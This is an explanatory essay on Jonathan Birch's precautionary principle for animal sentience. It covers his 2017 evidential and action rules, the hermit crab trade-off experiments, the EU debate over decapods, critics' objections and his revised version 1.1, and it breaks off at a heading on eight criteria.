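# Jonathan Birch's precautionary principle for animal sentience, from the 2017 paper to the sentience-candidate framework

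## What did Birch propose in 2017, and why?

Jonathan Birch's precautionary principle for animal sentience is a proposed rule for deciding which animals welfare law should cover when scientists cannot settle whether those animals feel anything. Birch, a philosopher of biology at the London School of Economics, published it in 2017. Under his rule, one sound experiment showing one credible sign of sentience in one species is enough to bring that species' whole order under the law. An order is a biological rank above family and below class, and the one discussed most often in this debate is Decapoda, which includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Birch revised the rule after other researchers commented on it, worked with colleagues on a test of sentience for the British government, and set out a wider framework in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*.

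In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, Birch (2017) uses "sentience" narrowly, to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, fear, pleasure and joy. In the broad sense, an animal is sentient if it has any subjective experience at all, even a neutral one such as seeing a rock. Birch chooses the narrow sense because he thinks experiences that feel good or bad are the ones that matter when legislators decide which animals to protect. An animal could in principle have experiences without finding any of them pleasant or unpleasant, and he notes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that insects may be like this.

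Sentience also differs from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli by the nervous system. Animals in nearly every phylum have this ability. Elwood (2012), in *Evidence for pain in decapod crustaceans*, describes it as the basis of a reflex that limits tissue damage, with no implication that the animal feels anything unpleasant. An animal that jerks away from a hot surface has therefore shown nociception, but it may or may not have felt pain.

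Nobody can answer that further question with certainty, and philosophers doubt that anyone can strictly prove the existence of feelings even in another human being. Many scientists had therefore urged lawmakers to give fish, octopuses and some other animals "the benefit of the doubt", often citing the precautionary principle, but the phrase does not specify how much evidence should trigger protection. For example, *EU proposals for a new directive on the protection of animals* is a submission from the Animal Procedures Committee, a British advisory body on animal experiments. The committee wanted a mechanism for adding decapods, such as crabs, to European law "as and when there is sufficient evidence". It proposed the balance of the evidence as the standard, but two experts could both accept that standard and still disagree about whether the evidence for crabs is sufficient.

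### From the Rio principle to a rule for animals

Birch starts from the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under that version, where environmental damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Critics, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, had called principles of this type vague or incoherent. To make the idea usable, Birch borrows an analysis by the philosopher Stephen John, who had applied precaution to public health. John splits the principle into a rule about evidence and a rule about action.

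Under the rule about evidence (John's "epistemic rule"), policymakers should set a deliberately low bar for accepting a live scientific hypothesis that links human conduct to a seriously bad outcome. Birch's example is the link between neonicotinoid pesticides and the collapse of bee colonies. A regulator should require some evidence of the link, but not so much that the colonies collapse before it can be gathered. Under the rule about action (the "decision rule"), policymakers should act promptly once the evidence meets the bar. They should not reopen the question of whether the outcome is worth preventing compared with their other goals, and should consider only which means of prevention is most cost-effective.

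Birch acknowledges that both rules are controversial. They will be rejected by anyone who thinks we should never lower the burden of proof for a factual claim, or never act without weighing expected costs against expected benefits. Birch does not try to persuade such readers. He is writing for people who already accept precaution and want to know what it commits them to.

He then substitutes animal welfare for the environment to get the Animal Sentience Precautionary Principle (ASPP). Under this principle, when there is a threat of "serious, negative animal welfare outcomes", uncertainty about whether the animals are sentient is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent those outcomes. The substitution only works if harm to animals can be serious on the scale that precaution was designed for. One animal's pain may not be, but Birch points to the number of animals affected if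 we are wrong about which ones can suffer. Fisheries catch roughly 1 to 3 trillion wild fish a year, and laboratories in the European Union alone used about 11.5 million vertebrates a year, along with an uncounted number of invertebrates.

ASPP calls for a low evidential bar but doesn't specify how low. The lowest possible bar would be to presume that every animal is sentient until someone proves otherwise, and Birch rejects this for two reasons. First, it would make the science of sentience irrelevant to the law, since it is hard to see what experiment could ever prove that an animal feels nothing. Second, it would extend animal protection law to nematode worms and fruit flies, seriously hindering the large amount of biomedical research that depends on them. The first reason is stronger because it holds however much weight one gives to the burden on research. The second shows that Birch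 lets that burden influence where he sets the bar, even though his decision rule tells policymakers to stop weighing it against the goal of protection once an animal has cleared the bar. He doesn't rule out protecting worms and flies, but he wants some evidence of sentience first.

His own bar has two parts, one for each of John's rules:

- **BAR**, the rule about evidence. For the purpose of writing animal protection law, the evidence that the animals of an order are sentient is sufficient if experiments meeting "normal scientific standards" have produced statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of the order.
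- **ACT**, the rule about action. Lawmakers should aim to bring all animals that satisfy BAR within the scope of animal protection legislation.

Birch later reworded both BAR and ACT. The 2017 versions state a sufficient but not necessary condition for protection, so an order that fails BAR may still deserve protection on other grounds. ACT also gives no reason to remove existing protection.

### Why one indicator, one species and a whole order

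A credible indicator is an observable trait that experiments can detect and that sentience would credibly explain. Birch leaves it to researchers in the field to maintain a list of these indicators together and revise it as they learn more. He points to existing lists for pain but notes that nobody had compiled comparable ones for fear, anxiety or suffering. He thinks three indicators of pain are especially important: learning to self-administer painkillers, learning to avoid places where something harmed the animal, and motivational trade-offs, in which the animal behaves as if it were weighing the avoidance of a harmful stimulus against something else it needs.

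Birch gives two arguments for treating these behaviours, unlike reflexes, as evidence of pain. First, each behaviour requires the brain to combine information about injury with other kinds of information and use the result to learn or decide. Many theories of consciousness connect experience with this sort of integration, though they disagree about much else. His second argument is simpler and does not depend on any theory of consciousness. He argues that felt pain is the best explanation of the behaviour, and that scientists routinely infer to the best explanation. He grants that this is a reason to believe in the pain, but not a conclusive one.

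Birch argues for accepting a single indicator on practical grounds. Getting good evidence of even one is already "a formidable task" in groups whose sentience is disputed, such as the decapods. If policymakers ask for another indicator each time researchers find good evidence of one, they cause the delay that a precautionary principle is meant to prevent.

For the same reason, Birch generalizes from one species to its whole order. There are about 15,000 species of decapod, and researchers on sentience have studied only a handful. Birch concedes that some species in an order might be sentient while others are not, but nobody is going to test each one. He stops at the order because the next rank up, the class, is too broad. The class Malacostraca includes crabs, krill and amphipods, and an experiment on a crab is weak evidence about krill. Similarly, among cephalopods, evidence from an octopus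 should extend to other octopuses, but squid and nautiluses need separate studies.

This leaves bony fish as an awkward case, because they have more than 40 orders. Birch replies that ACT gives no reason to withdraw the protection fish already have, that testing every order is feasible as a long-term aim, and that the orders people exploit most, such as those of salmon, cod and carp, tend to be the best studied. His argument supports using the order only as what he calls "the best compromise" between what scientists can test and what the law needs. It doesn't show that sentience follows the boundaries between orders.

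Birch's proposal excludes anecdotes and requires researchers to design experiments, and collect and analyse data, as carefully as they would for any other purpose. Evidence that does not come with significance tests, such as anatomy, must meet the usual standards for its kind. The proposal is lenient only in what policymakers infer from the evidence. They treat a species as sentient based on a single indicator, and then treat its whole order as sentient based on that one species. Anyone who objects that BAR is bad science must dispute these two inferences, and Birch would answer that both are policies for acting under uncertainty, not reports of what scientists have established.

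### The hermit crabs

Birch's worked example is a set of experiments by Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel on the common hermit crab, *Pagurus bernhardus*. A hermit crab has a soft abdomen and lives in an empty snail shell, which it needs for protection and which is usually scarce. When offered a choice, it reliably takes the shells of some snail species over those of others. This preference allowed Elwood and Appel to test whether crabs would trade off keeping a better shell against avoiding an electric shock.

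In one experiment, which Elwood summarises in his 2012 review, they shocked crabs inside their shells, starting at a low voltage and raising it with each shock. They recorded the voltage at which a crab first gave a brief jerk and the voltage at which it got out. The species of shell made no difference to the voltage of the first jerk, but crabs in the less preferred shells got out at a lower voltage than crabs in the preferred ones.

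Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, used a single level of shock, which they had judged to be just below what would drive a crab out of its shell. Only shocked crabs left their shells, though most stayed, and fewer left shells of the preferred species. The experimenters offered a new shell 20 seconds after the shock. Shocked crabs that had stayed in their shells were more likely than unshocked crabs to approach the new shell and move in. They also reached it faster, inspected it for less time and probed the opening less with their claws, which is how a crab behaves when its present shell is a bad one.

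Appel and Elwood (2009), in *Gender differences, responsiveness and memory of a potentially painful event*, varied the delay between the shock and the offer of a new shell, and found that shocked crabs still approached the new shell more readily after 30 minutes and after a day.

The argument rests mostly on the difference between the jerk and the exit. The crabs jerked at the same voltage in any shell, as one would expect of a reflex. If leaving the shell were also a reflex, the voltage at which they left should not have depended on the shell, but it did. Something in the crab must have combined the shock with the value of the shell it stood to lose. Elwood reports a further test in which crabs that could smell a predator left only at a higher voltage, and *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016) uses the same design with predator odours,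 harmless odours and no odour.

Elwood says that the results are consistent with pain and that there is a "strong possibility" of it, but that nobody can state categorically that decapods feel pain. That seems right. The experiments rule out a simple reflex, but a nervous system might weigh two inputs against each other without feeling either.

This evidence meets BAR. A motivational trade-off is a credible indicator of sentience, the researchers found it in one species of hermit crab, and Birch judges that their sample, protocol and statistics met normal scientific standards. Hermit crabs belong to the order Decapoda, so the evidence is sufficient for the whole order. Under ACT, lawmakers should therefore aim to protect all 15,000 or so decapod species, including lobsters and prawns.

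### Decapods and the 2010 European directive

Birch presents his rule as a precise version of what animal welfare scientists already do. His evidence is the revision of the European Union's 1986 law on laboratory animals. In 2003 a working group of experts advised the European Commission to add invertebrate species only on "sound scientific evidence" of sentience, while applying the precautionary principle. In 2005 the animal health and welfare panel of the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on such questions, recommended including decapods. It relied mainly on experiments with morphine in crabs, which later work has put in doubt. Birch thinks the panel followed the reasoning behind his rule, recommending protection for an order on good evidence of one indicator of sentience, although he notes that it never mentioned the precautionary principle.

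The Commission followed the advice in its draft of November 2008. In April 2009 the European Parliament's agriculture committee (2009) proposed changing a recital to call the inclusion of certain invertebrates "desirable" instead of "necessary". It said the original wording would regulate very large numbers of animals without improving their welfare. In May the European Parliament adopted *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2009), which kept only two groups of decapods on the list, Brachyura (the true crabs) and Astacidea (crayfish and clawed lobsters). Hermit crabs belong to neither group, so they would have had no protection despite some of the best evidence of sentience. Birch's choice of the order as the unit would have prevented this.

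Researchers resisted hardest in Britain, where a House of Lords committee supported including adult cephalopods and excluding decapods in November 2009. Understanding Animal Research reported this with approval in *Lords take balanced approach but concerns remain* (2009). The Commission and the member states then dropped decapods in negotiation, and the final directive of 2010 covered cephalopods, lampreys and hagfish. Birch thought this was partly the wrong way round, because he considered the evidence sufficient for decapods and found lampreys and hagfish difficult to assess.

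The episode only partly supports Birch's claim about current practice. The scientific advisers reasoned roughly in line with BAR, but the legislators, who had the same evidence, decided on other grounds.

### The bioscience sector's three objections

Those considerations came largely from what Birch calls the UK Bioscience Sector, a group of 11 organisations whose written response to the Lords ran to more than 250 paragraphs, according to Understanding Animal Research's *UK bioscience sector submits evidence to Lords* (2009). Birch takes three objections from that response and from the oral evidence. All three concern the drawbacks of protecting decapods, and none depends on showing that decapods feel nothing.

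The sector also objected to the bureaucracy, arguing that regulation would put new areas of research under official control "without any tangible animal welfare benefits". The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2008)543* (2008) put the extra cost of the whole directive at about €143.7 million a year, including some €45 million in administrative costs, before counting expected savings. Birch replies that the argument assumes scientists already treat their animals well, and that if it justified leaving decapods out, it would equally justify having no regulation of animal research at all, which nobody in the dispute wanted. He adds that oversight may matter more for animals whose sentience people doubt, because a researcher who thinks a crab feels nothing may remove its limbs without anaesthetic.

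This defeats the general objection, but a narrower one survives. ASPP requires cost-effective measures, and Birch offers no evidence on how laboratories were treating decapods or how much licensing would improve their treatment. The Animal Procedures Committee had no information on the use of decapods in Britain either. It suggested a cheaper option: regulating the care and use of invertebrates without requiring laboratories to submit statistics on them centrally. That would address much of the complaint about paperwork while keeping the animals covered by the law.

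One objection is that stricter European rules may push research to other countries. Birch first answers that a rule which drove large numbers of scientists abroad would fail by its own standard, since the animals would end up beyond its reach, and that the remedy would be lighter procedures. This answers the objection and suggests how to write the regulations. He also says that the concern is not serious enough to justify leaving decapods out. He compares it with the claim that cutting carbon emissions harms a country's competitiveness, which is a reason to keep the cost down but not to do nothing.

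That part is weaker. Birch doesn't estimate how much research would leave, and the worry had some basis. Understanding Animal Research pointed to the EU's directive on clinical trials, where the Commission had acknowledged widespread criticism that the rules had made Europe less attractive for research on patients. His answer is also in some tension with the decision rule. Calling a cost "not sufficiently serious" means weighing it against the goal, but under John's rule, policymakers should stop doing that once the evidence meets the required standard. Birch can rely on the rule instead, but that will not persuade anyone who doesn't already accept it.

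Birch is most worried by the objection that legal protection for decapods would create perverse incentives. Researchers have a duty to replace, reduce and refine their use of animals, and one way to replace a fish in a test of water pollution is to use a crustacean. The lighter paperwork for decapods encourages this switch while they remain outside the law, and protecting them would remove that incentive. Sir Leszek Borysiewicz, then head of the Medical Research Council, pressed this point with the Lords committee and spoke of such animals as eventual substitutes for primates.

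Birch accepts that the incentive to use decapods instead of fish may be worth keeping, because fish may have a richer form of sentience. But he argues that this affects what the law should require for each animal, not which animals it should cover. A legislature can protect decapods and still give projects that use them quicker authorisation and simpler reporting than projects that use fish. The Animal Procedures Committee took the stricter view that if decapods can suffer, using them "cannot be regarded as an alternative".

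Birch's reply succeeds logically, because leaving an animal out of the law entirely is a crude way to make it cheaper to use. In practice, though, it commits him to comparing degrees of sentience, which he has not worked out how to do. His rule of thumb is that animals with a greater degree of sentience should receive more oversight, but he says in the same passage that it is unclear how to define or estimate degrees of sentience, or whether such comparisons are possible at all. Lawmakers could write lighter rules for decapods now, but they would be guessing how much lighter to make them.

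## What did the commentators object to, and what did Birch change?

Birch's paper appeared in *Animal Sentience*, a journal that publishes other researchers' responses to its main articles. The paper drew 20 commentaries, 18 of them before Birch first replied. None of the commentators rejected precaution for animals altogether, and in *Refining the precautionary framework*, Birch (2017) reports being surprised by how sympathetic the responses were. Much of the argument was about how much evidence of sentience to require before protecting animals. Four commentators thought Birch's standard was too low in some respect and four thought it was too high, with the fish biologist Culum Brown in both groups.

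### Is one indicator enough?

Culum Brown, in *A risk assessment and phylogenetic approach* (2017), and the biologist Jon Mallatt wanted at least two credible indicators, so that the case for an order would rest on two independent lines of evidence. Woodruff, in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle* (2017), wanted substantially more, and suggested a set of tests like those toxicologists use to detect damage to the nervous system. He was partly concerned that opponents of regulation would exploit the considerable uncertainty left by a single indicator, as they exploited scientific uncertainty during the six-decade fight over leaded petrol in the United States.

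Woodruff took his examples from crabs. In 1988 and 1992, researchers reported that opiates dulled the defensive reactions of two crab species, apparently by relieving pain. Barr and Elwood (2011) then looked for the effect in the common shore crab and did not find it. Elwood (2017) explains in *Assessing negative and positive evidence for animal pain* that they offered crabs in a lit enclosure a dark shelter, which crabs like, but shocked them inside it. If morphine relieved pain, drugged crabs should have been more willing to enter than crabs injected with saline, but they were less willing. The drugged crabs were unresponsive for about 30 minutes after the injection and tended to stay out even when the shelter gave no shock. Morphine seems to make crabs unresponsive to everything, including things they see.

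This is a good reason to want a second indicator. If legislators had applied BAR in 1992, they might have extended the law to every decapod based on an effect that researchers had misread in the opiate studies.

Woodruff's other example was learning. Magee and Elwood (2013) repeatedly put shore crabs in an enclosure with two dark shelters, one of which gave shocks. By the third trial, significantly more crabs were switching from the shock shelter to the safe one than the other way round. In 2016 the same researchers placed an opaque partition between the shelters, so a crab could reach only one in each training trial. When the crabs could later choose between the shelters, they showed no preference for the safe one.

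Elwood denies that the second result cancels the first. A significant difference between groups shows that the treatment affected the animals under those conditions, while a non-significant one shows only that this sample did not respond on this occasion. He adds that the partition made the task harder because the crabs had to compare shelters they never encountered together, which studies of other animals have found more demanding. The crabs in the 2016 experiment also avoided shocks by leaving the shock shelter, and over successive trials more of them left and they left sooner.

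Elwood is right about the shelters, but his general argument goes too far. If several large repetitions of the 2013 experiment had all found nothing, that would be a good reason to doubt it. In the morphine work, Barr and Elwood also did more than report a negative result. They offered a better explanation of what earlier researchers had seen, which does undermine a positive finding.

Birch replies that one indicator is harder to establish than it sounds. Nerve endings that detect harm do not count, nor do reflexes or classical conditioning, which a spinal cord can produce on its own. As in his original paper, the animal must combine information about an injury with other information. He now links this requirement to the function of unpleasant feelings, which is plausibly to guide decisions. An injured animal sometimes does best to flee, carry on or tend the wound, so it needs a way to weigh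 the injury against everything else.

The fish biologist Jay Stauffer objected that an animal could avoid a stimulus it disliked without being in pain. But Birch's definition of sentience covers any experience that feels bad, so an animal that felt dislike would be sentient even if it felt no pain. It is still uncertain whether the animal feels anything at all, and Birch accepts that all these behaviours "might conceivably occur without pain".

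Birch is more worried that requiring a second indicator could become another reason for delay. The EU's advisers had relied on opiate studies in 2005. The laboratory that cast doubt on those studies also produced better evidence of sentience, but by 2017 neither the EU nor Britain had responded to that evidence. Birch nevertheless concedes that a single indicator may sometimes call for urgent research instead of immediate protection. Decapods would pass the two-indicator test anyway if the hermit crabs' trade-offs and the shore crabs' learning both count, so the dispute matters mainly for animals that few people have studied.

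Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour, raised a different doubt because computers can do some of the learning that researchers treat as a sign of sentience. Her example was MoNETA, an artificial neural network from 2012 with 32 million simulated neurons. It controlled a small robotic rat and learned to find a platform in a water maze, a standard laboratory task for real rats. If MoNETA felt nothing, this kind of learning does not require sentience.

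Birch excludes robots that merely follow a program for displaying pain, but he is not certain that a network that learns feels nothing, so he denies that its learning proves that learning can occur without sentience. Even so, anyone who thinks it very unlikely that MoNETA felt anything has some reason to treat similar learning by a crab as weaker evidence of sentience. Birch declined to extend ASPP to AI, calling that "a different debate for another occasion", and took it up only in later work.

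### Should weaker evidence count?

In *Will the precautionary principle broaden acceptance of animal sentience?*, Leadbeater (2017) proposes reversing the burden of proof. The law would presume that all animals are sentient, and anyone wanting to exclude a species would need strong evidence that it is not sentient. Birch had already rejected a universal presumption, partly because it is unclear what could count as evidence of non-sentience. He now adds that if a lack of credible indicators counted, the proposal would be roughly equivalent to BAR. He also doubts that the presumption would achieve much. The EU's Lisbon Treaty already describes animals in general as "sentient beings", yet European directives cover only some animals, which legislators choose case by case.

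Browning (2017) made a more modest proposal in *Anecdotes can be evidence too*. Browning, a zookeeper completing a doctorate in philosophy, wanted to accept as evidence repeated, independent observations by people who know a species well. Imitation by orangutans did not recur in the laboratory, so scientists accepted it only after researchers had compiled many one-off observations. Octopuses had also done badly in experiments, which often failed to interest them, but their keepers told stories of their cleverness. Browning reports that European researchers published at least 370 cephalopod papers using potentially painful methods between 2005 and 2011. After the new European rules took effect in 2013, there were no such studies up to 2015. She thinks lawmakers could have prevented much of that suffering by taking the stories seriously.

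In *Not statistically significant, but still scientific* (2017), Rachael Brown makes a related case for weak findings that point the same way. Findings can be weak because samples are often small, the available animals may be unusually used to people, and a test designed for rats may not suit another species. Brown argues that several weak positive findings are still better evidence than a mixture of weak positive and negative ones. Birch relies on inference to the best explanation, and she sees no reason why that inference should have to start from a single significant result.

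Birch agrees that anecdotes can teach us about animals, but he excludes them as evidence for making law because the people involved have opposing interests, and one side can always dismiss an anecdote by doubting the person who told it. Both sides can check whether an experiment met normal scientific standards. The debate over decapods gave each side reason to distrust the other. The 2005 European panel put decapods in a category for which evidence "clearly indicates" that animals feel pain, which overstated what anyone knew at the time. The UK bioscience sector replied that "extensive studies" had found no such evidence, although no extensive studies had been done and the newest studies had found some evidence. Birch would allow anecdotes for other purposes, such as deciding which research to fund.

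This is a good argument, but it also supports Woodruff's case. If the bar must be high enough to withstand attack by opponents of regulation, one indicator may not be enough either. Birch cites political resistance as a reason not to lower the bar, but gives it less weight when others ask him to raise it.

The sociologist Leslie Irvine questioned whether statistical significance deserves so much trust, since other researchers have failed to repeat many published findings. Birch replied that BAR should follow normal scientific standards, even if those standards change. Some psychologists had proposed lowering the threshold for significance from p = 0.05 to p = 0.005. Elwood's results would not meet the new threshold, and Birch accepted that researchers would then have to repeat the experiments with larger samples.

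The hardest case was *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism that attaches itself to a surface and feeds by drawing in water. Reber, in *What if all animals are sentient?*, defends a theory that consciousness begins with the cell, and he believed that microbes already satisfy BAR. The evidence comes from experiments on *Stentor*. In the early 1900s the zoologist Herbert Jennings directed a stream of carmine particles at the cell. It bent away several times, then reversed the beating of its hairs, then contracted into its tube for longer and longer periods, and finally broke loose and swam off. In 1961 the biologist Vance Tartar added that recently fed cells were more likely to persist through these stages, while unfed ones tended to leave at once, which looks like a motivational trade-off.

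Jennings and Tartar were specialists who observed the organism closely, so their reports would come close to meeting Browning's standard. Birch can exclude the reports because neither is a statistically significant experimental result. He adds that the apparent trade-off might be mechanical, for instance if the mechanism for feeding interferes with the one for detachment.

If good experiments confirmed it and then found further indicators, Birch sees two options: remove those indicators from the list because organisms without nervous systems show them, or give *Stentor* some basic legal protection. He isn't sure which he would choose. The first would be awkward for him, because if scientists may drop an indicator when an organism they consider non-sentient shows it, a sceptic about crab sentience can ask them to drop the indicators that crabs show.

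### Bayes factors instead of significance tests

Seth and Dienes (2017), in *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*, accept Birch's general approach but would change how he measures evidence. A conventional significance test can provide evidence against the "null hypothesis" that a treatment has no effect, but not for it. A Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by the probability of the same data if there is none, can provide evidence either way.

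Here is an invented example. Twenty crabs choose between a safe shelter and one that has shocked them. If they have learned nothing, each picks the safe shelter with probability 0.5. If they have learned, let that probability be 0.75. Suppose 15 crabs pick the safe shelter. The Bayes factor is then

(0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵) ÷ 0.5²⁰ ≈ 13.7

so the result is nearly 14 times as probable if the crabs have learned. If 13 crabs pick the safe shelter, the factor is about 1.5 and the experiment has told us very little. If only 10 do, it is about 0.06, which favours the hypothesis of no learning by about 18 to 1. A significance test at the usual 0.05 level would put the results for 13 and 10 crabs in the same category, "not significant". Bayes factors therefore supply what Elwood's argument about negative results lacks, a way to distinguish evidence of no effect from an uninformative experiment.

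Seth and Dienes would also use Bayesian reasoning to estimate how likely the species is to be sentient. The odds of sentience after an experiment are the odds beforehand multiplied by the Bayes factor. Suppose that learning to avoid the shelter is four times as probable in a sentient species as in a non-sentient one. Someone who began with even odds for an octopus should now put the probability at 80%. Someone who began at 10% for a nautilus (odds of 1 to 9) should move to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. The starting probabilities would also rest on evidence, such as whether the animal has brain structures that work like those linked to consciousness in mammals. Policymakers could decide separately how large a Bayes factor they require, and accept a smaller one where an error would affect very large numbers of animals.

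The proposal works well for judging whether crabs learn, but it is harder to use for judging whether they feel, because no experiment supplies the figure of four. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how often non-sentient animals behave this way, which is close to the question they are trying to answer. Seth and Dienes rightly argue that explicit assumptions are at least open to scrutiny, but the bioscience sector and an animal welfare panel would probably start from very different ones.

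In *On crabs and statistics*, Birch (2018) responded to Elwood, to Seth and Dienes, and to a critique by the fish-health scientist Ben Diggles. He discussed the link between avoidance learning and sentience, the relevance of the conflict between Bayesian and conventional statistics, and the risks to decapods in aquaculture. His earlier reply to Irvine had left room for Bayesian methods. If they became the normal standard in the field, BAR would adopt that standard too, although Birch would have to replace the phrase "statistically significant".

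### Conflicting precautions and expected welfare

Klein (2017), in *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments*, revived the old complaint that precautionary principles lead to contradictory advice. By a precautionary principle, we should not use decapods in research because they may be sentient, but we should also continue that research because it might help to cure cancer.

Birch answers that there are separate precautionary principles for particular risks, including ASPP, rather than a single principle covering every decision. ASPP would bring research on decapods under regulation without banning it, and could never require such research. Birch also adopts the philosopher Daniel Steel's test of proportionality, which has two parts. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the principle behind it does not also prohibit it, and efficient, meaning that it reduces the threat with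 as few side effects as possible. Birch admits that ASPP would conflict with other precautionary principles if protecting animals created a credible risk of an environmental or public health catastrophe, but he sees no such risk.

For decapods that seems right. The consistency test is harder to pass when protecting one animal shifts the harm to another. The bioscience sector had pointed out that regulating crustaceans removes a reason to use them instead of fish, which ASPP also covers. The burden of protection would also rise sharply if it included insects. Birch says he never denied that fruit flies are sentient. He would accept regulation of research on them if the evidence led there ("so be it"), with simple procedures for approving projects.

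The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Birch had conceded too much to critics by presenting precaution as an alternative to weighing costs and benefits. Ng (2017), in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, derives the principle from that weighing. We should act when *p* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is the size of the harm we would prevent, and *C* is the welfare lost by preventing it. Suppose that boiling a crab alive reduces its welfare by 100 units if it is sentient, and that stunning it first reduces human welfare by 1 unit. Stunning is then worthwhile whenever the probability of sentience is above 1%. If stunning reduced human welfare by 20 units, the probability would have to be above 20%. Someone who puts the probability at 10% should support stunning in the first case and oppose it in the second.

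On this view, the evidential bar should depend on the stakes, and cheap measures may be justified before there is the experimental evidence that BAR requires. Birch is sympathetic to Ng's justification, but he doesn't want ASPP to depend on it. People who believe in a duty to protect animals from unnecessary suffering can accept ASPP without being utilitarians. He also asks what common unit could measure a crab's suffering against food prices, jobs and paperwork. The 100 and the 1 in the example are made up. Birch expects arguments over the real figures to go on indefinitely, and a fixed evidential bar lets policymakers act without settling them.

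It does not remove the comparison, though, because ASPP covers only cost-effective measures, and someone still has to judge whether the benefit to the animals is worth the expense. Birch makes this judgement, which he calls qualitative, when he says that protecting decapods is worth the cost. Ng's formula also shows, as a single bar does not, that evidence good enough to justify putting shelters in lobster tanks may not justify closing a lobster fishery.

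### Does welfare law miss the larger wrong?

Joel Marks, a philosopher, accused Birch of "fiddling while Rome burns". He thought it obvious from watching them that even clams and scallops are sentient, and he saw animal welfare rules as a sop that lets consumers feel better about industries that should not exist. Jones (2017), in *The precautionary principle*, supported Birch's proposal but made a similar point. He argued that better evidence of sentience would not help the cattle, pigs and chickens used in farming, about 42 billion by his count. Scientists are nearly certain that these animals are sentient, and the animals suffer terribly despite the laws that cover them.

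Birch disagrees that clams are obviously sentient. He doesn't expect to persuade people who reject welfare reform altogether, since he is arguing with those who think fish or invertebrates could not possibly be sentient. He is also more hopeful about Britain and the EU than Jones is about the United States. In November 2017 the British government had promised to recognise animal sentience in law in some form, after criticism for leaving the Lisbon Treaty's article on sentience out of its Brexit bill.

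Jones's figures show that legal protection can leave enormous suffering in place, but Browning's figures on cephalopod research suggest that it can still change how people treat animals quite quickly. Laboratories are a small and closely supervised setting, so the effect on farms or fisheries could be much weaker.

### Version 1.1

Birch left ASPP unchanged and added three things to his two rules, calling the result version 1.1:

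- **BAR** now allows inference across related orders. If two orders each have sufficient evidence, and normal methods of evolutionary classification indicate that a third is probably sentient too, the evidence for the third is also sufficient.
- **ACT** now covers every human use of the animals. Once an order is within the law, any legislation relevant to its treatment should include cost-effective welfare measures, whether it concerns food production, research, conservation or recreation.
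- **ACT** now also provides for urgent research. Where people dispute whether an order satisfies BAR, or where experiments have found one indicator but not two, governments may fund further research as a high priority and review the order's status soon afterwards. If nothing significant turns up either way, they should presume in favour of protection.

Culum Brown suggested the change to BAR. Suppose that experiments show indicators of sentience in carp and in salmon, which belong to different orders. If sentience is unlikely to have evolved separately in each, their common ancestor probably had it, and so probably do the other orders descended from that ancestor. This removes much of the difficulty with bony fish, because researchers would no longer have to test every order. Stauffer and Mallatt objected to using orders at all, because modern classification groups animals by descent and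 treats ranks as artificial. Birch kept the order as his unit because it is familiar and he wanted a broad one. If researchers had studied one species and none of its relatives, a rule based only on descent would protect that species alone.

The philosopher Eze Paez had asked which practices the law should regulate, and Birch answered with the wider scope of ACT. It shifts attention away from laboratories, which had dominated the European dispute. Birch points to live boiling, live carving and the removal of claws, and cites a commentary by Gemma Carder, who found lobsters in British food outlets crowded together without shelter. Elwood thought protection should apply first to the commercial sector, which processes billions of decapods and other possibly sentient invertebrates a year. He noted that science uses relatively few and supplies the evidence about them.

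The research clause is Birch's largest concession, and it fits badly with his other rules. Under BAR, one indicator is still sufficient, and ACT still directs lawmakers to include every order with sufficient evidence. Yet the new clause lets them delay protecting an order that has one indicator but not two. Birch sets no deadline for the review beyond "a short period of time", which is a risk given his own account of how long decapods had waited. The clause reduces this risk by ending with a presumption in favour of protection if the research is inconclusive. But that presumption would also cover *Stentor* after one properly confirmed trade-off and inconclusive research, if Birch is willing to treat a single-celled organism under his rules, as he does in his reply to Reber.

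## How did the idea become an eight-part test, and what did British law do with it?

A scientist who advises a government on crab welfare has to decide, while the evidence is still disputed, whether to say that crabs feel pain. The adviser might say they do when they don't (a false positive), or fail to say so when they do (a false negative). Scientists usually try harder to avoid false positives. In research on animal minds, this habit is called Morgan's canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental capacity if a lower one would explain its behaviour.

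*Animal Cognition and Human Values* (Birch 2017, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2018) argues that this habit is bad for policy when the question is whether an animal feels pain. If regulators wrongly assume that octopuses feel nothing, researchers may legally cut off the animals' limbs without anaesthetic, whereas wrongly assuming that octopuses feel pain is unlikely to make any animal suffer much.

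Birch requires stronger evidence for some mental states than for others. In one experiment, cows learned to push a button that opened a gate to food, and their heart rates rose when they worked it out. The researchers took this as some evidence that cows enjoy learning. But if farmers installed puzzles on that basis and the puzzles frustrated the cows, the cows would be worse off. Birch therefore wants stronger evidence before recommending puzzles than before regulating to prevent pain.

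He expresses this as a rule for maximising expected welfare. If *p* is the probability that the animals have the mental state, an adviser should affirm it when

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > (welfare lost by a false positive) ÷ (welfare lost by a false negative)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that unsuitable puzzles would reduce a herd's welfare by 20 units and that withholding suitable ones would reduce it by 10. Providing puzzles would then be justified only if the probability that cows enjoy them were above about 67%. If needless action meant a loss of 1 and failure to act a loss of 99, as might be the case for pain, a probability just above 1% would be enough.

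Unlike Ng's similar formula, this one leaves out human welfare. Birch reasons that ministers and industry already represent human interests, so an adviser who included them would count them twice. But if a crab feels nothing, protecting it does it no harm, and the loss from a false positive is zero unless the rule harms some other animal. Any probability of pain above zero would then be enough to justify protection, even for a nematode worm. Birch still asks for credible scientific evidence, but that requirement doesn't follow from the formula.

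An adviser who can only affirm or not affirm also can't tell lawmakers how strong the evidence is. Birch's next work for policymakers graded the evidence before making recommendations.

### Eight criteria and five grades

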